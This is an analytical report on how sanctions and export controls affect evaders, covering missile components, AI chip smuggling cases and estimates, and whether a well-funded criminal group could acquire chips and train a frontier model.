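North Korean missiles offer another clue to how long sanctions delay an evader, because manufacturers often stamp chips with a date. The British group Conflict Armament Research took apart the remains of one that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. More than three quarters of the parts dated from 2021 to 2023, according to Reuters' *Debris from North Korean missile in Ukraine could expose procurement networks*. Although the UN had restricted North Korea's arms trade since 2006, most parts had therefore gone from a factory to a broker, into a missile and on to Ukraine in about three years at the most, and some in much less.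 Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* reports that the vast majority of the parts carried Western brands.

Eleven governments now monitor this trade through the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which they formed in October 2024 after Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel that did the same work. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) cites the missile findings as evidence that North Korea obtains foreign parts through third-party distributors. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) reports that North Korean officials have paid with stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of an ordinary one, in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in ammunition. Some of North Korea's money comes from stolen cryptocurrency.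 MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that workers sent abroad earned it another $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

Even with that income, North Korea doesn't always get genuine parts. *North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that Conflict Armament Research has since found that the country relies heavily on counterfeit American and European parts for its missiles and drones. The finding suggests that sanctions limit its access to originals, though some buyers may have chosen fakes because they were cheap, or distributors may have cheated them. The missiles still flew, and MSMT cites a press report that they became more accurate as Russia sent back data on their performance.

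The evidence for the most dramatic claim about faulty goods is much weaker. In 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the share of defective chips in shipments from China had risen from 2 to 40 per cent. The Insider's *Share of defective microchips from China to Russia* traces the figure to a single source in the Russian electronics market, who blamed buying from intermediaries instead of factories. Russia's industry ministry said it had heard of no such increase, and the South China Morning Post could not confirm the report. The explanation is plausible, since buyers who can't go to the manufacturer also lose its quality checks, but the figure is too poorly supported to use.

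The price of smuggled goods doesn't include every cost of evading sanctions. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *GRU involvement in importing dual-use goods* describes Russian military intelligence helping to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. It also finds that Russia's arms industry imports even basic components because domestic ones fall short of military standards. Russia can assign intelligence officers to this work without adding their salaries to the price of a chip.

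### When one delivery is enough

Russia has paid more for sanctioned goods and, on the better evidence, received less, so the claim that controls fail because goods still arrive describes its case poorly. Like the defenders of nuclear export controls, Emlinger and Lefebvre expect a ban to raise the buyer's costs rather than keep goods out altogether, except for a few particularly sensitive products.

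The exception matters a great deal for a small buyer. Russia's war uses up components every day, so a 27 per cent shortfall does damage. Risinger and colleagues point out that Russia needs so many components that it depends on whole jurisdictions ignoring the controls, not just on a few clever smugglers. If a gang needs only eight chips, a single delivery is enough for the control to have failed, even if national statistics show that the same control has been very successful.

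### From loose chips to AI servers

Most of the chips in these studies are small, cheap and widely sold. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* notes that most microchips need an export licence only for a few destinations, such as Russia and Iran, and that their size makes them easy to resell and smuggle. A chip can pass lawfully through several distributors before one of them sends it somewhere forbidden, and by then the manufacturer may not know who has it.

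An AI server is a large machine containing several expensive chips, memory, power supplies and cooling. Few firms sell them, so a hidden buyer has few sellers to try, and each has more reason to scrutinize a large order from an unknown company. A server also has to run for months or years, whereas the electronics in a ballistic missile have to work only once, for a few minutes. When a server breaks down, its owner needs spare parts, software updates or a technician, and asking the manufacturer for any of these could reveal where the server is.

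High value makes smuggling more attractive, though. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia* simulates trade under export bans and finds that the incentive to re-export goods through countries outside the sanctions is especially strong for high-end products and grows as controls tighten. The simulated result is plausible because forged papers and a front company cost much the same whether the crate holds $10,000 of components or $1 million of servers. Smugglers have already used dummy servers to disguise American AI chips bound for China.

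Computer-controlled machine tools may be the closest match to AI servers on the common list. Both are large, expensive and precise. Before the war, Russia bought the overwhelming majority of these tools from countries that later joined the sanctions. They are now the only group on the list that Russia imports more of than it did before the controls, largely because it turned to Chinese manufacturers, at a mark-up of nearly 300 per cent. A hidden buyer of AI servers could do the same only if another manufacturer made good enough servers and was willing to sell them to him.

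At four times the normal price, the test group's $1 billion would buy what an ordinary customer gets for $250 million. That would hardly matter to a group that wanted a few servers to run an existing model, but it would be a serious loss to one that hoped to train its own. Delay could do even more harm than the higher price. While a bearing that arrives a year late is still usable, AI chips fall behind the frontier. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a shipment of chips that arrives a year late will be only a fifth as large, relative to those runs, as it would have been on time.

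## The record of AI chip smuggling

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most capable AI chips to China. Most of the chips smuggled there are Nvidia designs: the A100, the later H100 and H200, and the newer B200. American court cases give the most detailed account of the smugglers' methods.

Most of the public record of chip smuggling consists of criminal complaints and indictments, which prove less than a guilty plea does. A complaint is an investigator's sworn accusation. An indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecution's evidence and decides whether it justifies a trial. A guilty plea is an admission in court that leads to a conviction without a trial, but it settles only the guilt of the person who makes it.

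### Five American cases

Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li controlled Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they used it as a front to buy AI chips, some of which Brian Raymond supplied through his electronics company in Alabama. With a fourth defendant, Jing Chen, they allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, using false paperwork and fake contracts. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The group allegedly received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. All four were under indictment when the government announced their arrests in November 2025.

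In a larger case, Operation Gatekeeper, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, with shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million came from China to pay for them. The chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations.

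The chips that reached China may have been worth far less than $160 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), citing the plea agreement, counts 1,776 chips that reached China. At about $25,000 each, the price its table implies for two other batches of H100s, they would have cost about $44 million. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash during the operation. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

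The same investigation led to charges against two other men. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, of obtaining chips through buyers who pretended the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. His workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, Sandkyan, and the export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly helped recruit inspectors for the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

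By far the biggest case involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker known as Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers in its name. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and delivered them through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

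The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a firm figure for only part of the diversion, at least $510 million of servers in a few weeks of April and May 2025. When Supermicro came to audit the servers that August, the defendants allegedly had thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. They later used some of the same replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker getting them ready.

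Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, and lists obstruction of justice among Sun's four counts. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that servers went to China, but it does not settle what Liaw knew or did.

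Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company EarthMade Computer, was arrested next, on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a three-count indictment. Lui allegedly bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with documents that named acceptable end users. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months.

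The Department of Justice accuses three people, Zheng, Kelly and English, of trying to smuggle AI chips by using Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers from a Californian hardware firm. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of which contained a controlled chip. The orders failed the supplier's checks. Such checks are less useful when a supplier's own managers help deceive it, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case.

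The largest sum in each case is often much more than the amount that investigators have traced to China.

| Defendants | Largest figure in the case | Traced or alleged to have reached China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | 400 A100s, 50 H200s and ten supercomputers | 400 A100s | Indictment, November 2025 |
| Hsu and Hao Global | $160 million exported or attempted | 1,776 chips | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
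| Liaw, Chang and Sun | $2.5 billion bought | At least $510 million in servers | Guilty plea by Sun; denial by Liaw; Chang a fugitive in March 2026 |
| Lui | More than $300 million | More than $300 million | Indictment, September 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million ordered | No delivery from this order | Criminal complaints |

### From court cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated total smuggling, including undetected smuggling, by separately calculating how many chips left lawful supply chains and how many smuggled chips were on sale in China. The two estimates should be similar because nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages.

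The first calculation starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power (about 111,000).

The evidence against Megaspeed is much weaker than in the Supermicro case. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may have gone to China, but the gap alone does not prove it. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials have been investigating since 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 the government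 stopped well short of a charge, promising only to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

To allow for these doubts, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Adding the middle of both ranges to the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for false or exaggerated reports leaves about 154,000. Epoch's central guess is that a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, which brings the total to roughly 610,000. Its full calculation repeatedly draws random values from each range instead of using the middle, and has a median of 530,000.

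This estimate depends most on the guess about what share of smuggling has been detected. If 80 per cent was detected, the total would be about 190,000, and if only 10 per cent was, it would be about 1.5 million. That is almost the whole range Epoch gives for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. The central guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, and Epoch gives the top of its range for that rate as 80 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another.

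The second calculation starts with sellers in China, where trading in the chips is legal and many vendors advertise. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch assumes that 38 to 150 sellers operated that year, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Around 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have handled 120,000. Epoch thinks that about 18 per cent of smuggled chips bypass these sellers, which would raise the 2024 total to about 146,000.

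Volumes probably rose in 2025, partly because the United States restricted the H20 from April to July. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with earlier controls. For both years together, the market method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents (range 230,000 to 2.3 million).

Epoch averaged the two sets of results, with more weight on the first, to reach its published estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The two methods agree reasonably well, but both rely on some of the same cases, and ranges this wide would overlap even if one method were badly wrong.

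The market method came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In late 2023, a CNAS analysis judged that smuggling was still fairly small. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist later estimated for CNAS that about 140,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Many of the chips in that estimate are older A100s, so the total is equivalent to only about 103,000 H100s. Epoch's estimate for that year is higher, at 159,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models.

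### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs data can provide evidence of smuggling even when prosecutors and reporters haven't found a smuggler. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

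Smuggling would explain why the gap runs in that direction. A Chinese importer has little reason to disguise a server he can lawfully sell, but the exporter in Malaysia may need to declare it as something else. In October 2026, for example, Malaysian officials intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips, which had been declared as electric components. The Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers were going from one Asian country to another.

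The pattern could also have innocent explanations. Two customs services may classify the same machine differently, or one may count goods in transit that the other ignores. Server imports also include machines without restricted chips. Juniewicz therefore describes the pattern only as consistent with smuggling.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price implied by Epoch's Supermicro figures, or fewer if the declared values included a smuggler's mark-up. A flow of that size through one country would make the bottom of Epoch's range easier to believe, but it would not be enough to determine whether the true total is 300,000 or a million. Epoch may also have already counted some of the servers.

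### Chinese-owned buyers in California

A Chinese-owned company can also get advanced chips by buying them openly in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California. One of them, RiCloud AI in San Jose, is an Nvidia preferred partner, which gives it priority access to chips and technical support. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, adds that Nvidia classifies sales to RiCloud as domestic in its filings.

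The other company changed its name after its parent was blacklisted, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). Some of these Chinese-owned firms later leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

A sale within California is not an export just because the buyer has a foreign parent. If the chips stay in San Jose, nobody has diverted them, although the owners in China may benefit from the computing power. The company may have changed its name to get past sellers who check customers against blacklists, or to drop a damaged brand.

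The sales to Southeast Asia are harder to judge. A Californian firm that supplies servers to a Malaysian data centre may be doing ordinary business, but Lui's company was also a Californian firm that sent servers to Malaysia, and prosecutors say those servers went on to China. The paperwork for the two kinds of sale can look identical, so telling them apart requires checking where the servers are and who is using them. CBS News said the ownership gave China potential access to the technology, which is a weaker claim than diversion.

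A buyer's ownership is still a good reason for a seller to investigate. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (December 2026) reported that a Southeast Asian partner of Nvidia works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. A seller that checked only the address on the order would miss such connections.

### Who the customers were

The government's announcements usually refer to the buyers only as customers in China. But a senior FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government, though none of the three charges against him depends on who the customer was. In the Gong and Yuan case, the alleged conspirators included employees of a Chinese AI company.

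The best evidence about individual buyers comes from C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. It searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. Private companies bought smuggled chips too. In a case that Epoch AI cites, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance maker.

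Some sellers also look for customers outside China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. These claims don't prove that any chips were delivered, but they suggest that a foreign buyer with money could at least find a potential seller.

No case in this record has a criminal gang or a terrorist organisation as its end user. This is some evidence that gangs have not bought chips in large quantities, since thousands of chips need a building and a great deal of electricity, and investigators have been looking hard for missing ones. There is very little evidence about small purchases, because prosecutors have concentrated on exports to China, and a gang that bought one server in Texas and ran it there would probably never appear in an export case. Gangs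 may also have had no reason to buy chips if they could rent computing power or use somebody else's model.

### Trafficking chips and using them

Smugglers' ability to move billions of dollars' worth of AI chips does not show that criminals could own and run them, even though the people who moved the chips were allegedly criminals themselves. Smuggling a server means handling it for a few weeks, which is different from owning and running it.

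In several of these cases, customers supplied the money. Hsu received more than $50 million from China, and the Tampa group allegedly received its $3.89 million from there too. A broker who handles $300 million of a client's money does not have that amount to spend on chips for himself.

A criminal buyer would also need somewhere to put the servers. According to the Supermicro indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the Southeast Asian company "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying. It supplied only a name for the order form and a rented warehouse, and the customers in China had to run the servers themselves.

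The test group already has the money to buy chips. At the prices in Epoch's Supermicro figures, $1 billion would buy about 56,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a group that relied on smugglers might get between 28,000 and 38,000. It would then have to house and run them, and no group in the smuggling cases has done that without a state or an established company behind it.

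The argument is much stronger for one or two servers, because smuggling on that scale does not require a billion-dollar organisation. In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. The 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth $268,000 on average, close to the price of a single server. Epoch AI's list includes a college student who handled six A100s.

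The number of chips needed depends on the type, though. Even the larger A100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 20 to hold the weights of Kimi K3, compared with the eight newer chips that AMD used. The 400 A100s in the Tampa case would in principle be enough for 20 copies.

A gang that kept its servers might also find it easier to deceive inspectors than a smuggler would. The Supermicro defendants allegedly needed replicas because the real machines had gone to China while the paperwork placed them in Southeast Asia. A front company that kept its servers at the declared location could show an inspector the real ones, and would have to lie only about who owned the company and what the servers were for.

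An order for a single server, which costs about $300,000, might not prompt a visit. William's $120 million order was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

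## Whether a criminal group could train its own frontier model

The argument that a criminal group could not train its own frontier model has four premises: the training run would cost more than criminals have; they could not get enough chips, or the electricity and buildings to run them; somebody would notice; and the work would take so long that the model would no longer be at the frontier when they finished. Any one of these premises, if true, would be enough to stop the group. Whether each is true depends largely on the size of the run.

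### What a frontier run costs

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, but developers seldom publish their training compute and newer models may have used more. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts a 2026 frontier run at about 3 × 10^26. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos may be one of the first models big enough to make full use of 10^27. Runs above 10^26 are no longer rare. Epoch AI dates the first, Grok 3, to February 2025 and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

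Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run, which has risen from less than a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions now. The estimates include energy and the part of the chips' working life that each run uses up, but not the experiments that come first, which usually cost far more than the run itself. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of the models it released.

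Spending has since risen sharply. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, including running its models for customers. The test group's $1 billion would cover about nine days of spending at that rate.

### How much money criminals have

Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files or threaten to publish them, are poorer than their reputation suggests. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*, citing the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, reports that victims paid about $820 million that year, 8 per cent less than the year before. That total for all the world's ransomware gangs is about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on training.

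Theft can pay better. North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, or 59 per cent of the total stolen worldwide, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025). Most of it, about $1.5 billion, came from a single intrusion in February at the exchange Bybit, which the FBI blamed on North Korea. The thieves worked for a state, so the case is weak evidence of what an ordinary gang could steal, but this one theft brought in more than the test group's entire budget.

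The Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, allegedly had far more money. The Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* announced charges of fraud and money-laundering conspiracy against its chairman, Chen Zhi, in October 2025. Prosecutors say he ran walled compounds where trafficked workers, often under threat of violence, talked victims around the world into fake cryptocurrency investments. The government also sued for ownership of 127,271 bitcoin already in its custody, then worth about $15 billion. Chen was at large at the time, and no court had tested the allegations.

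Converting that much money into a form a supplier will accept is difficult but not unusual. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. Nearly all criminal groups lack the money to train a frontier model, but the Prince Group may have been an exception.

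### A cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a group gets 10,000 H100-equivalents and trains a model on them for 90 days. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. Real runs are slower because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a utilisation, the fraction of the maximum that a run achieves, of 40 to 70 per cent for frontier runs. At 40 per cent, the cluster performs about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the run comes to about 3 × 10^25 operations.

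Even 40 per cent is a high estimate for beginners. Denain and Wu assume between 15 and 35 per cent for the main training runs of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, partly because their chips exchange data more slowly.

The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory, so the cluster would need 1,250 eight-chip H200 servers. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the price of each server at about $450,000 and its maximum draw at 10.2 kilowatts. Together, the servers would cost about $560 million and draw up to almost 13 megawatts. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for network switches and other equipment, which brings the total draw to a little over 14 megawatts before cooling.

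Newer chips give more processing power for the money. At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the same capacity would cost only $180 million. Renting it for 90 days at the rates Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, would cost between $32 million and $65 million.

| | The 10,000-chip run | A run the size of Grok 4's, also in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
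| Operations | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| H100-equivalents | 10,000 | About 163,000 |
| Power before cooling, with H200 servers | About 14 megawatts | About 240 megawatts |
| Price of the servers | $180 million to $560 million | $2.9 billion to $9.1 billion |
| Rent for 90 days | $32 million to $65 million | $530 million to $1.05 billion |

The 10,000-chip run is about a sixteenth of the size of Grok 4's. It is much closer in size to the run for the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and Epoch AI lists among the models that took more than 10^25 operations. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs in a month, and expected that number to more than double by the end of 2026.

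A model from the 10,000-chip run would still be much better than GPT-4 if the group knew how to use the training methods developers have found since. But it would not be a frontier model, because the leading companies use the same methods with far more chips.

### Chips, power and buildings

A criminal group could plausibly get 10,000 H100-equivalents. The alleged smugglers in the Supermicro case handled many times that number, and export controls would not usually stop a group that kept its chips in the United States. A cluster of that size would be small by industry standards. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and is still about ten times the size of the criminal group's cluster.

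Getting 163,000 would be harder. That is more than the entire quantity Epoch AI attributes to the Supermicro case, and the test group could not pay for that many even at the lowest price in the table. The Prince Group's alleged $15 billion would have been enough to buy them. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would also have been enough to pay for a complete data centre of nearly 400 megawatts instead.

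Electricity would be a small part of the cost. Including cooling, the 10,000-chip cluster would need 17 to 20 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average price in Epoch AI's cost model, 90 days of power would cost less than $4 million. A new building with its land and grid connection would add roughly $175 million, if a small site costs as much per megawatt as a large one. The group could avoid most of that expense by renting space in an existing data centre.

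A training run the size of Grok 4's would need as much power as a small city, and a utility would have to agree to supply it. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centers, at about a gigawatt, take around two years to build. The Prince Group allegedly ran compounds full of workers and phones for years, so criminals can operate large sites. But prosecutors say its executives bribed officials and used political influence in several countries to protect the business, and the test group has no such protection.

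### Hiding a data centre

Private analysts have become good at finding large data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. To distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse, they look for cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They then estimate how much power the computers use from the number and size of the cooling units. When the researchers checked this method against other evidence, their estimates fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values.

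Paper records can also help investigators find a hidden data centre. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may name the owner and include blueprints. Chip purchases can expose a site too, though Barnett warns that smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply-chain records investigators would use to trace them.

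Even so, Epoch AI estimates that in December 2026 its database covered only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest is missing because the researchers give priority to the biggest sites, not because it is secret. They acknowledge that they may have missed many data centres below 100 megawatts, so they could also miss a 20-megawatt site. An intelligence agency could search harder by intercepting messages and recruiting informants, but it would first need a reason to look.

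A criminal group might not need to hide the building, because data centres are ordinary businesses and a front company could run one openly while hiding who owned it. Its purchases would still attract attention. The H200 servers for this cluster would cost more than four times as much as the $120 million order that Nvidia staff had to inspect. Even if an inspector found every chip in place, the group would have to deceive suppliers, bankers and engineers for months about the company's owners, money and purpose.

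The need for secrecy is therefore little reason to doubt that a criminal group could carry out the 10,000-chip run, but a strong reason to doubt that it could carry out one the size of Grok 4's. Barnett adds that better ways of training one model across many small sites could make large runs harder to detect.

### Renting the computers

Renting would remove several of these problems, because the provider already has the chips, the building and the power. A group that wanted a single run would also save a great deal, since it would pay for three months of use instead of buying machines that last for years. For companies that train models continuously, owning is cheaper. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that cost estimates based on cloud rental rates were, on average, about twice as high as estimates that spread the cost of the hardware over its life.

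Plenty of computing power exists outside the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced ones probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Not all of the rest is for rent, though. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity on a contract of several years. The rates in the table may therefore be too low for a new customer who wants thousands of chips for three months.

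MiniMax and Z.ai both released models that people pay to use, though neither company was at the frontier. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud companies and spent $141 million on it in a year, much less than the test group has. Z.ai spent $216 million. Both companies also had experienced researchers and a lawful business to show suppliers.

At the rates in the table, the test group could in theory rent enough chips to repeat Grok 4's training run, but one attempt would use between half and all of its money. The group would also need a provider willing to lease 163,000 chips to an unknown company. The provider would have the company's payment records, might check its identity, and could end the lease before training finished.

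### Hijacked computers and cryptocurrency mines

Hijacked computers are much less suited to training a frontier model than to mining cryptocurrency, which criminals often use them for. Each machine can mine alone, so a criminal who loses one loses only that machine's earnings. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, and a slow or missing machine can hold up the rest. Hijacked office computers and cloud accounts would have mismatched chips, ordinary internet connections and owners who might disconnect them at any moment.

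Breaking into a single large cluster would solve the connection problem, but the owner would almost certainly notice. At the rental rates above, 10,000 chips earn between $360,000 and $720,000 a day, and their usual users would quickly complain about losing access. An intruder might steal a few hours or days of computing, but not three months.

Prosecutors say the Prince Group ran a large bitcoin-mining business and used it to launder money. According to the indictment, the business ran on money stolen from victims, and Chen boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". He could not have trained a model with ordinary bitcoin-mining machines. Their chips have circuits for only one calculation, a scrambling function called SHA-256, and those circuits can't multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training. The machines also lack the memory to hold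 a model and the fast links needed to split one between them.

Some other cryptocurrencies were once profitable to mine on graphics cards, which can train small models. But most of those cards have little memory and slow connections, so thousands of them would make a very poor substitute for an AI cluster.

A cryptocurrency mine's site is more useful for training AI than its mining machines, because it already has a grid connection, transformers and some cooling. Several lawful mining companies have converted their sites into AI data centres. A criminal owner could do the same and would have a plausible explanation for the power bill, but would still have to buy all the AI servers, the network connecting them and probably better cooling.

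### Falling costs and a moving frontier

The best objection to this argument is that training keeps getting cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability at least threefold a year, and Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar rises about 49 per cent a year. Together these trends would cut the cost of matching a given model by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A training run that costs between $530 million and $1.05 billion in rented compute would cost between $26 million and $52 million two years later. A group that can wait will eventually be able to afford any fixed level of ability.

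A criminal group that spends the same amount on training every year will not catch up with the frontier. The compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, while a fixed budget buys only about one and a half times as much compute as the year before, so the gap grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year. Better methods do little to close it, because the leading companies have them too, often before anyone else.

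Latecomers may also need less computing for experiments because they can learn from the leaders. Denain and Wu reason that, if so, latecomers would put a larger share of their research computing into final training runs. MiniMax's share was 23 per cent, compared with OpenAI's 10 per cent, but it falls to about 12 per cent without MiniMax's video models. Z.ai's share was also only 12 per cent. Three companies are too few to establish how much a latecomer saves.

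Training for longer is also a poor substitute for more chips. The 10,000-chip cluster would need four years to match Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can still get a better model.

### What the test group could train

With careful spending, the test group could get much more computing power than in the 10,000-chip example. Epoch AI's cost model implies that about $880 million would pay for a 23-megawatt data centre, including some $600 million of new servers. At the Supermicro price, those servers would provide around 33,000 H100-equivalents. If the group ran them for nine months at 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly 60 per cent of Grok 4's total.

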